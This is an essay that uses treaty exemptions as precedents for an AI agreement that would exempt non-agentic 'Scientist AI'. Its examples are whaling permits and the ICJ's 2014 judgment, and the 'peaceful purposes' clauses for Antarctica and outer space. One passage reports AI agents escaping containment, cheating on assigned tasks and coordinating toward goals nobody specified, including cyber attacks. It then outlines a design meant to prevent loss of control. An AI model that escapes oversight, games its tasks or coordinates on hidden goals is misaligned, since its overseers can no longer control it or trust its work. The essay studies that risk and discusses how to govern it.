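# Peaceful-use exemptions in arms control as precedents for exempting scientific AI

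## What a peaceful-use exemption is, and the one proposed for scientific AI

A peaceful-use exemption is a treaty clause that leaves some uses of a restricted technology lawful. The use that a clause names as lawful, such as medicine or research, is its permitted purpose. The conventions against biological and chemical weapons contain such clauses, and so does the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The whaling convention of 1946 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are not arms control agreements, but they also contain exemptions. Under all of these agreements, someone has to distinguish the permitted activity from the forbidden one, even though both often involve the same equipment and material.

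Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem, and drafts of AI agreements written since 2023 already contain several kinds of exemption. One possible agreement would restrict agentic AI, which pursues goals by planning and taking actions, but permit non-agentic AI, which explains or predicts and has no goals of its own. The clause permitting non-agentic AI would be a scientific AI exemption.

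### Why treaties leave some uses open

Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Botulinum toxin treats muscle spasms and is among the most poisonous substances known. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Banning the toxin or the centrifuges outright would prevent their use in medicine and power generation as well as in weapons.

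The weapons treaties therefore prohibit weapons and encourage peaceful uses. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists promoting peaceful chemistry among a member's positive obligations, alongside destroying its weapons capability. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, even lets a state keep some of what it made for war. Article II requires members to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office.

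Exemptions also matter in bargaining, because a government that expects to lose vaccines or electricity by signing a treaty has little reason to sign. Countries without the technology have the most to fear from a ban that freezes other countries' lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss at length the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to give an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, which the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the reviewed works, attribute the refusal to a perception that the plan would cement American dominance. They contrast it with the relative success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which protects civil nuclear energy. This contrast is limited evidence for exemptions, because they credit the later treaty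 to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and shared interest in stopping further proliferation. Exemptions probably help bring states in, but it is hard to tell from two cases how much they help.

### Four ways to draw the line

Treaty drafters have mostly used four methods.

- By declared purpose: the whaling convention lets a government license its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research.
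- By type and quantity: the Biological Weapons Convention forbids germs and toxins of kinds and in amounts that have no peaceful justification.
- By case-by-case application: under the Montreal Protocol a government nominates an essential use, one needed for health, safety or the functioning of society and without a feasible alternative, and the treaty's members decide whether to allow it.
- By place or facility: the Chemical Weapons Convention as a rule confines production of the most dangerous chemicals on its lists to one small facility per country.

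In practice, treaties combine the methods. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention joins the second method to the first by requiring that the types and quantities have a justification in "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention combines them more explicitly. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion.

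Such a rule covers substances nobody has yet invented, which a list cannot do. But it depends on intention, which inspectors cannot see. The limits on type and quantity partly solve this problem by giving inspectors something they can check. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks could justify holding a few milligrams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

### Judging an exemption

Two clauses that permit the same purpose can work quite differently, depending on who decides what qualifies, what test they apply, and what ceiling they set. A clause is self-judging if the state that benefits decides whether its own activity qualifies. The other members can then complain but cannot refuse the exemption. "Scientific research" is a loose test. Requiring that there be no feasible alternative is tighter, and outsiders can argue about it with evidence. A ceiling in kilograms, or in numbers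 of animals, holds even when everyone disagrees about motives. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The remaining two questions are who checks that the permitted use stays peaceful and how long the permission lasts. In nuclear energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, together called safeguards, to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Other treaties rely on members' own reports. If a permission lapses unless renewed, the user has to make the case for keeping it, whereas if it is permanent, whoever wants to remove it has to make the case for doing so.

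An exemption's record can then be judged by whether it stayed narrow and whether it drifted. It stayed narrow if the exempted activity remained small or shrank, and kept to its stated purpose. Both conditions are needed because an activity can stay small while its purpose changes. An exemption drifted if the accepted reading of its clause gradually widened while the text stayed the same.

An exemption enabled a covert programme (forbidden work that a state hides) if permitted work supplied the cover, equipment or skills for it. The fact that a state ran both a permitted programme and a hidden one is not enough. Even where an exemption did enable a covert programme, a determined government might have built the weapon without it, at greater cost or a few years later.

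The two outcomes can vary independently. A tiny permitted laboratory can train the people who later run a weapons plant, while a huge civil industry may never be used to hide anything. Neither outcome fully measures breakout time, which is the time a state would need to turn permitted capabilities into forbidden ones. A state can openly shorten its breakout time for years while complying with the terms of an exemption.

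### Scientist AI

The case for restricting agents in particular rests on how they behave. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories from data, give probabilities for answers, and take no other action. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

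The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each one a set of cause-and-effect statements in ordinary or formal language. It keeps many theories at once and weights them by two things: how well a theory predicts the observations, and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten bits of needless complication cost it a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then takes a question $X$ with a candidate answer $Y$ and returns a probability, averaging over the theories $T$ in proportion to their weights:

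$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but only one predicts that a drug will harm patients. An ordinary neural network may settle on either theory and make a confident prediction. Averaging the two theories' predictions instead gives about a 50% chance of harm.

Bengio and colleagues argue for separating the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. Physical laws are also short, but using them to work out a molecule's properties can require more computation than a supercomputer can provide. If this holds generally, a modest amount of real data could be enough to learn the world model, and the developers could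 then train the inference machine on examples that the world model generates.

Scientist AI would also be unusual in how it treats human text. A chatbot learns to continue what people write, so it may also pick up their motives. Scientist AI would take a written sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

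### What makes it non-agentic

The 2025 paper breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A classifier trained only to match the data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer makes errors on one class count double. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

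Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its affordances would be limited to reporting probabilities. Each well-formed question has one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system couldn't choose an answer for its effect. To keep out goals, the developers would train it on a fixed dataset with no reward for anything that happens in the world, and it would carry no memory from one question to the next. By their own argument, restricting either affordances or goals would be enough, but they restrict both, following the ordinary engineering principle that safety measures should overlap.

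In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to formalize this design argument. They call a predictor disinterested if its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, and how far training could concentrate on that share by accident. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards that coordination.

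The theorem's guarantee depends on those two estimates, which rest on argument rather than measurement. The paper lists requirements for a method of separating claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or the safety of any agent that somebody builds around the predictor. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on theories for particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate.

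### Why it is a candidate for exemption

Its designers expect three uses: speeding up research, screening the proposed actions of other AI systems, and helping to build safer and more capable AI later on. Only the first resembles medicine or nuclear power in the older treaties. Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle that doesn't require the AI to be an agent. The system weighs competing theories and proposes experiments, preferring those that would best distinguish between the theories. It can estimate this in advance by assuming a theory is true, simulating the outcome, and calculating how much that outcome would change the weight given to each theory. People then run or simulate the experiment, and the new data go into the next round. Software that predicts protein structures, the paper's best-known example, already shows that a system can advance biology without pursuing goals.

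The proposal offers roughly what an exemption needs: a benefit that states would be reluctant to give up, and a claim that the danger lies in a property the permitted version lacks. Unlike older exemptions such as the one for chemicals, which separates two uses of one molecule, a scientific AI exemption would separate two kinds of machine. That puts it closer to the "type" in "type and quantity" than to declared purpose. If the distinction is real and an inspector can verify it, the clause would depend much less on anyone's intentions.

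It would still depend on them somewhat. A non-agentic system can help a malicious user design a bioweapon, and a user might also turn a predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. But they write that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and they call for legislation and international treaties.

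Even if science can do without agents, researchers may already have agentic tools they would not want to lose. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that "AI scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse the results, have produced several findings that laboratories later confirmed. This does not prove that discovery requires agents, because biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and Zitnik calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". But researchers who have such tools would naturally ask for an exemption for AI used in science, whatever its design, and that wording would also exempt the systems the agreement was meant to restrict.

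## Scientific whaling: permits a government grants itself, 1946 to 2026

Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, concluded in December 1946, allows governments to license the killing of whales for research. Governments used this exemption sparingly for four decades. Then a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect, and from 1987 to 2013 Japanese ships killed about 10,000 Antarctic minke whales under permits from their own government. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme Japan was then running fell outside the exemption.

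### The terms of Article VIII

The clause begins "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention" and lets any member government give one of its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government may limit the number of whales, add other conditions as it "thinks fit", and revoke the permit at any time. It must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission, on which every member government has one seat. Whaling that meets the article's conditions is exempt from the Commission's catch limits and sanctuaries, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment on the clause, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

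Article VIII also requires the permit holder to process the carcass "so far as practicable" and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. The rule was probably meant to prevent waste, since an adult Antarctic minke whale weighs 8 to 10 tons and a fin whale 60 to 80. But it also allowed a research programme to earn money from every whale it killed.

On its face, this clause is self-judging, with no ceiling, no end date and no definition of research. *Science Friction* (Caddell 2014), a legal commentary on the judgment, traces the idea to the United States, which wrote a research exemption into its own law when it implemented the first whaling treaty, from 1931. A 1937 agreement adopted the exemption, and the 1946 convention kept it. Commercial whaling was lawful throughout this period, so a permit mattered mainly to someone who wanted to take a protected species or hunt out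 of season.

Members quarreled over research permits early on. In 1957 Norway accused the Soviet Union of using them to enlarge its harvest, and in 1962 the Commission decided that governments should consult its Scientific Committee about proposed permits. But the hunts stayed small. Caddell cites Japan's permits for 1961 to 1963, which covered three right whales a year.

### What the moratorium changed

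The convention keeps its detailed rules in an annex called the Schedule, which the Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. A member that objects in time isn't bound by the amendment. In 1982 the Commission amended the Schedule to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 Antarctic season. Japan objected and went on whaling. It took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic that first season, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*.

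Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986, largely because of American pressure, and had to comply from the end of the 1986–87 season. Its Antarctic research programme began the next season. *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2007), a table by the conservation group WWF, lists Japan's Antarctic minke whales under "objection" for 1986–87 and under "scientific permit" for 1987–88.

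Permit catches then grew sharply. Another WWF briefing, *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, counts 840 whales that Japan killed under permit in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. Over the next two decades or so, it counts 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone, or roughly 400 a year. The worldwide increase was smaller. Caddell cites an estimate that the rate of scientific catches from 1986 to 2002 was almost three times the rate from 1949 to 1987.

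Like Japan, South Korea and Iceland used the clause in this period. South Korea took 69 minke whales under permit in 1986–87. Iceland, which had not objected to the moratorium, killed an average of 90 whales a year under permit from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by several campaign groups. It exported them even though Commission members had adopted a resolution by consensus that the products should mainly be consumed locally. Iceland ended its programme in 1990 and left the Commission in 1992.

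While commercial whaling was legal, a research permit gave a whaling company little it didn't already have. Once the commercial catch limit was zero, a permit became the only way a member that had not objected to the limit could keep a factory ship working in the Antarctic, even though the wording of Article VIII had not changed.

### JARPA and JARPA II

Japan's programme, the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA), ran for 18 seasons, from 1987–88 to 2004–05. It aimed to estimate the size of minke whale stocks in the southern hemisphere and so help settle the Commission's argument about whether the moratorium was necessary. Japan first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then dropped the sperm whales, cut the minke sample to 300, and from 1995–96 raised it to 400, plus or minus 10 per cent. In total, Japan killed more than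 6,700 minke whales under the programme.

Australia, which later took Japan to court, argued that the programme had been a disguise for commercial whaling from the start. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the aim was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". A study group commissioned by the Japanese government recommended scientific whaling in 1984 for the same reason. Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context. Supporters of the moratorium had justified it by the lack of good data on whale stocks, so Japan said it made sense to start collecting the data as soon as possible. That argument had some basis, because the moratorium itself required a review based on the best scientific advice.

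Australia and Japan disagreed about how much JARPA contributed. Australia described JARPA's main goal as estimating natural mortality, the chance that a whale dies of natural causes in a given year, and called this practically unachievable. Australia also argued that the new method for setting catch limits, which the Commission agreed on in 1994, didn't need the data JARPA got from dead whales. Japan answered that in 2010 the Scientific Committee had accepted a mortality estimate based on those data. The Court didn't resolve the disagreement because it wasn't asked to rule on JARPA's legality.

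JARPA II followed without a break in November 2005. Its plan listed four objectives:

- monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem;
- modelling competition among whale species;
- tracking changes in the structure of the stocks;
- improving the management of minke whales.

The second of these concerned krill, the small crustaceans that all three target species eat. One hypothesis was that earlier overhunting of large whales had left a surplus of krill, that minke whales had multiplied by eating it, and that the recovering large whales were now competing with them for food. Testing such hypotheses required data on several species, so Japan added fin and humpback whales to the sample.

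| Species | Yearly target under JARPA II | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06; about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons at zero | none |

The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation established in 1987 that the government subsidised and supervised. Ships followed tracklines that scientists had set in advance. If the crew met a lone whale of a target species within three nautical miles of the line, they took it, and from a school they took two at random. A commercial whaler would instead go for the largest animals in the areas where whales are densest. But the institute also sold the meat to help pay for the research. In October 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee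 that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat", which he said people prized for its flavour as sashimi.

### Review without the power to refuse

Since 1979 the Schedule has required governments to submit proposed permits to the Scientific Committee before issuing them. A proposal must state the aims of the research, the number, sex, size and stock of the whales, the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part, and the likely effect on the stock. The Committee can comment on a permit but can't authorise or forbid it. When its members disagree, it generally doesn't adopt the majority's view. The Commission can only recommend that a government reconsider.

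The Commission criticised Japan's research whaling many times. Caddell lists resolutions from 1997 to 2007 declaring that the Japanese programmes did not meet critical research needs, or that researchers could get the same information without killing whales. In 2003 the Commission called scientific permits "contrary to the spirit of the moratorium". None of these resolutions was binding, and Japan voted against many of them. The Commission couldn't restrict research whaling by amending the Schedule either, because Article VIII exempts it from the Schedule's limits.

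The launch of JARPA II shows how little the review could do. Japan submitted its plan in March 2005, before the Committee had completed its final assessment of JARPA. Sixty-three of the Committee's scientists declined to review the new plan until that assessment was finished, and sent separate, critical comments. Japan issued the permits in November anyway. When the final review of JARPA took place in December 2006, JARPA II had completed a season at double the old sample size.

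### How the Court read the clause

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and New Zealand later intervened on Australia's side. The court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, which Australia had done through a general declaration in 2002 and Japan in 2007. Japan argued that an Australian reservation about maritime boundaries excluded the case, but the judges unanimously rejected this argument.

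On the merits, Japan at first argued that research whaling lay entirely outside the convention and that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research. It said judges could intervene only if a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Australia and New Zealand wanted a narrow reading that would serve conservation. The Court adopted neither approach, holding that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or set its conditions, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

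This was the decisive step because it meant Article VIII was no longer self-judging once a case reached the Court. Japan had made the step easier near the end of the hearings, when its lawyers agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the test was whether a government's decision was objectively reasonable, supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. A state that refused to concede this might have faced a more cautious judgment, though the wording about perception suggests the judges would have tested for more than bad faith anyway.

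The Court then split "for purposes of scientific research" into two conditions. A programme has to involve scientific research, and the killing has to be *for purposes of* that research.

For the first half, Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods that are lethal only when nothing else will work, peer review, and no harm to the whale stock. The judges replied that these criteria reflected what one of Australia's experts considered good research and were not in the treaty's text. They offered no definition of their own, but accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research because it had research questions and its scientists collected data systematically.

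The decision therefore depended on the second half, for which the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It would not judge whether the objectives were important or whether the methods were the best available. It also set aside officials' private motives, since governments often pursue several goals with one policy. But the research objectives alone had to justify the scale of the killing, and the government that had issued the permits had to explain how they did.

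By the same reasoning, a government could lawfully sell the meat, and using the money for research did not by itself disqualify a programme. But a government could not kill more whales than the research required in order to raise money for it.

This test avoids much of the difficulty of proving intention, because an outsider can compare a sample size with the question the sample is meant to answer. An AI inspector could similarly compare a laboratory's computing budget with the research question it is meant to answer.

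### Applying the test to JARPA II

The first factor was whether Japan needed to kill whales at all. Both sides agreed that nobody can examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents while it is alive, so the judges didn't find lethal methods unreasonable in themselves. But they expected Japan to have done some analysis of whether biopsies, satellite tags and sighting surveys could reduce the number of whales killed. Japan had accepted that it had to give due regard to the Commission's recommendations on this point, and it claimed to kill no more whales than necessary, which implied that it had done this analysis.

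When one of the judges asked Japan for its analysis of non-lethal methods, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised opposing views within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, after JARPA II had begun, and it discussed the earlier programme, JARPA. The paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether a smaller kill combined with more non-lethal work would be enough.

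The largest part of the judgment dealt with sample sizes. JARPA II's minke target was about double the last JARPA target, and Japan attributed the increase to more ambitious objectives. But the two plans overlapped considerably, and Japan itself had said that the research items and methods were basically the same. Japan also said it could not wait for the final review of JARPA before starting JARPA II because the data had to be continuous. The judges saw no reason why the first two trial seasons could not have stayed at JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales if continuity was so important.

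They then looked at how the planners had arrived at 850. For each thing they wanted to measure, such as the pregnancy rate or blubber thickness, the planners calculated how many whales they would need to detect a change of a given size within a given time. The figures below show how many minke whales they would need each year to detect a fall in the pregnancy rate, if 90 per cent of mature females were pregnant at the start.

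| Yearly fall to detect | Over 6 years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

The differences are so large because of the ordinary statistics of fitting a trend. If $d$ is the yearly change and $T$ the number of years, the required annual sample $n$ behaves roughly like this:

$$n \propto \frac{1}{d^{2}\,T^{3}}$$

Doubling the smallest change the study must detect, $d$, cuts the required sample to about a quarter, and doubling the length of the study, $T$, cuts it to about an eighth. A planner can therefore get almost any sample size from a scientifically sound formula by choosing $d$ and $T$. The JARPA II planners chose six years and a change of 1 to 1.5 per cent, which gave a sample of 663 to 1,617 whales.

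Nobody in the case disputed the formula. Australia complained that Japan had wanted about 850 whales and had fitted the inputs to that number afterwards. The Court did not say which inputs were best, but it noted that the plan gave proper reasons for only one of the six measurements behind the minke target, and that the unexplained choices kept leading to about 850. During the hearings, Japan's lawyers first said that the six-year period matched the programme's own review cycle, and later that it matched the review period for the Commission's method of setting catch limits. Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, described the period as arbitrary. He thought the minke target was about the right size, but he had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he didn't object to that.

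The targets for the two larger species, fin and humpback whales, were instead too small. The planners used a 12-year period, which produced smaller numbers, and settled on 50 of each. By the plan's own calculation, detecting a particular change in the age of sexual maturity required at least 131 of each species a year. Walløe called the fin whale part "not very well conceived". Most of the fin whale population lived north of the research area, and the ships could only haul smaller animals aboard, so the sample could not be random. These flaws also undermined the minke target, which Japan had justified by the need to study competition among all three species.

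Japan's actual catches further weakened its case. Its permits still listed 50 humpback and 50 fin whales, but it had killed hardly any fin whales and, after a request from the Commission's chair, no humpbacks. It attributed the low minke catches to a fire on its factory ship and to sabotage by the activist group Sea Shepherd. The judges accepted that sabotage might have contributed, but catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still give useful results if the study ran longer or was less precise. The judges took this as a reason to doubt that Japan had ever needed 850 whales.

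Three further factors counted against the programme:

- It had no end date, only six-year phases with a review after each. The Commission's guidelines called for a time frame with intermediate targets.
- Since 2005 it had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers. These used data from seven whales and two whales respectively, and neither related to the programme's objectives.
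- Japan's evidence of cooperation with other research institutions came from JARPA. Walløe suggested that working with foreign programmes would be difficult for personal and political reasons, given how contentious lethal methods were.

No single factor decided the case. The papers are weak evidence on their own, because the minke study had completed its first six-year phase only in 2011 and the fin and humpback studies needed 12 years. The strongest evidence was the mismatch within Japan's own plan. Judges can see without training in marine biology that 50 is less than 131, and that a study of three species can't work with data from one.

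### The vote and the dissents

The Court held on 31 March 2014, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not fall within Article VIII. It did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling, because it reasoned that under the convention all whaling is subject to the moratorium unless it is for research or aboriginal subsistence. Japan had therefore broken the zero catch limit, and by taking fin whales it had also broken a ban on factory ships and the rules of the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and to issue no more for that programme.

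The court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for review, but filing the right documents on time did not guarantee that the research was genuine.

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented from the main finding. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014), Yusuf argued that the reasonableness test is not in the convention. He would have checked the permits against the requirements of the treaty and its guidelines, such as submitting proposals for review and sharing results, both of which Japan had done. He also found it paradoxical to say that a programme is scientific research but not for purposes of scientific research, because that would mean, he wrote, that its designers had arrived at research by accident.

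The paradox is weaker than it looks, because a programme can include real research and still kill several times as many whales as the research needs, in which case the surplus deaths have some other purpose. But Yusuf thought that scale could not be the test, since the lawfulness of killing any number of whales, even one, depends on whether it is for research. He added that the majority called 850 whales too many without naming a reasonable number, and that choosing one is a job for scientists.

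He also had some evidence on the science. In 2012 the Scientific Committee had recommended using JARPA and JARPA II data in its own population models. It had also criticized poor proposals in the past, as in 1987, when it asked the Commission to urge South Korea to withhold its permits. Yusuf concluded that the Committee was the right body to judge JARPA II, and that the majority had implied bad faith on Japan's part. According to Caddell, the dissenters were also uneasy about judges assessing scientific method at all, which Judge Bennouna called perilous.

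Yusuf acknowledged that the Committee can't refuse a permit, so sending the question back to it would have left the question where it had been since 1979. His complaint about the missing number is harder to dismiss. The judgment requires a government to justify its sample but doesn't specify how large the sample may be, so a government that writes a better plan can try again. Caddell counted this as a merit. In his view, the ruling kept a broad right to kill whales for research and added a clear duty to justify it. He expected any replacement programme to face further lawsuits.

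### After the judgment

Japan said it would comply and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. Within the year it had drafted a successor programme, NEWREP-A, which would take 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and drop the other two species. An expert panel convened by the Scientific Committee concluded in 2015 that the plan did not demonstrate a need for lethal sampling. Japan issued the permits anyway, and its fleet sailed again in December 2015.

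Two months earlier, in October 2015, Japan had amended its declaration accepting the Court's authority to exclude disputes about research on living marine resources and about their conservation, management or exploitation. Caddell's expectation of further litigation had depended on the declaration before this change. The interpretation of Article VIII still stood, but Australia could no longer use the declaration to enforce it against Japan in the Court.

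Japan had also been killing whales for research in the North Pacific since 1994, under a separate programme that the judgment did not cover. In 2017, Japan replaced that programme with a new plan for minke and sei whales.

Japan's special-permit whaling ended when Japan left the convention. In September 2018 the Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced in December that it would withdraw, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Commercial hunting began the next day. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, dates Japan's special-permit whaling from 1987 to 2019. The government now sets its own commercial quotas and confines the hunt to Japan's territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, so the fleet no longer hunts in the Antarctic. The fleet takes a few hundred whales a year, mainly Bryde's, sei and minke whales, and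 in 2024 the government also allowed it to hunt fin whales.

As of 2026, the text of Article VIII has not changed since 1946, and no member appears to be killing whales under it. Norway and Iceland hunt commercially and do not need research permits, because Norway objected to the moratorium in time and Iceland rejoined the Commission in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium.

### Did the ruling narrow the exemption?

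Japan's new plan cut the combined yearly target in the Antarctic from 950 whales to 333 and dropped two species. The reduction in whales killed was much smaller, because JARPA II had rarely come near its target. JARPA II caught about 450 minke whales a year on average, so 333 was roughly a quarter less, but it was more than three times the 103 caught in 2012–13. The new plan also had an end date, which JARPA II had lacked. Japan had corrected several of the defects the judges identified but continued the activity that Australia had sued to stop.

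The legal meaning of the clause narrowed more durably. A member that relies on Article VIII today has to show, rather than just assert, that its catch numbers follow from its research questions. In practice, that reading would bind a government only where someone can bring a case against it, and a government can withdraw its consent to the Court far more easily than renegotiate a treaty.

The immediate cause of Japan's departure from the convention was its defeat in the 2018 vote on commercial whaling. The ruling probably contributed by making research whaling harder to defend, since every sample size now needed a justification that critics could challenge. How much it contributed is unclear, because Japan resumed the Antarctic hunt after a one-season pause and continued it for four more seasons.

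Much of the whaling therefore moved. Antarctic whales benefited because the hunting there stopped, but in Japan's own waters commercial whaling replaced research whaling. Japan no longer pretended that the hunt was for research, but it was also no longer bound by the convention's limits or required to submit its plans to the convention's scientists. The exemption had kept Japan in the treaty for three decades, during which Japan killed well over 10,000 whales under it. Japan left the treaty when the exemption was no longer worth the trouble.

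## "Peaceful purposes" in Antarctica and outer space, 1959 to 2026

The whaling convention restricts an activity and exempts research from the restriction. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead permit use for "peaceful purposes", but neither defines the phrase. For more than six decades, governments have taken it to rule out military activity in Antarctica. In Earth orbit, most spacefaring governments take it to allow any military activity short of aggression, and in September 2026 the United States announced that it had weapons in orbit.

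### What the two treaties permit

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It gives military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against treating these examples as the whole rule. The study treats military measures as only one way a state could use Antarctica for non-peaceful purposes.

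The article then exempts military personnel and equipment used for science or another peaceful purpose. Polar research needs heavy aircraft and ships, and armed forces own many of them. Australia's Antarctic programme, for example, uses an air force C-17 transport plane. Article I therefore allows soldiers in Antarctica as long as their activities there are peaceful. Article V similarly bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste but lets states power a station with a reactor.

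Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, repeats much of this wording for the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may use them "exclusively for peaceful purposes", may not build military bases or test weapons there, and may send military personnel to do research. But Article IV doesn't apply the phrase to the space between celestial bodies, including Earth orbit, where it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

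| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful purposes" | binding | binding | in the preamble only |
| Weapons | no tests of any weapon, no military measures | no tests of any weapon, no bases or manoeuvres | no weapons of mass destruction |
| Military personnel | for science and other peaceful purposes | for science and other peaceful purposes | no restriction |
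| Inspection | any station at any time | by reciprocal visits, with advance notice | no right to inspect |

### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive"

The United States first proposed a much stricter rule for space. On 10 October 1957, six days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, called for international inspections to ensure that every launch had "exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes". He was willing to proceed without waiting for progress in other arms talks. The Soviet Union rejected the offer.

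Lodge used the non-military reading of the phrase, under which a peaceful use has no military function. Under the non-aggressive reading, a use is peaceful if it complies with the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force but allows self-defence. This reading lets armed forces use space for communications, navigation and spying, and arguably for keeping weapons ready.

American policy moved from the first reading to the second within about five years. Grunert (2021), in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?*, attributes the change mainly to reconnaissance satellites. The Eisenhower administration wanted to use them to observe the Soviet Union, and it realised that an exclusively peaceful rule could hinder this. Its 1959 space policy stated that peaceful use "does not necessarily exclude military applications". It also ordered a study of how to define peaceful use "in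 a manner that would best serve the interests of" the United States.

In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. presented the new definition to a United Nations committee. He said that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive and beneficial", and that until general disarmament the test of a space activity should be whether it was lawful, not whether it was military. He also argued on practical grounds that the same technology often served both military and civilian users, and nobody could easily separate the two.

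The Soviet Union objected to the satellites, and *Surveillance from Space*, a Cold War article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, sets out the two legal positions. The United States claimed a right to know about preparations for war inside a closed society, and argued that its satellites were defensive and therefore lawful under the Charter. The Soviet Union replied that it would never start a war, so a system for watching it could only help an attacker and was itself aggressive.

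Each government took its own good intentions for granted, which is the main weakness of the non-aggressive reading as a rule. Nearly every state describes its own forces as defensive, so in practice each state largely judges its own compliance.

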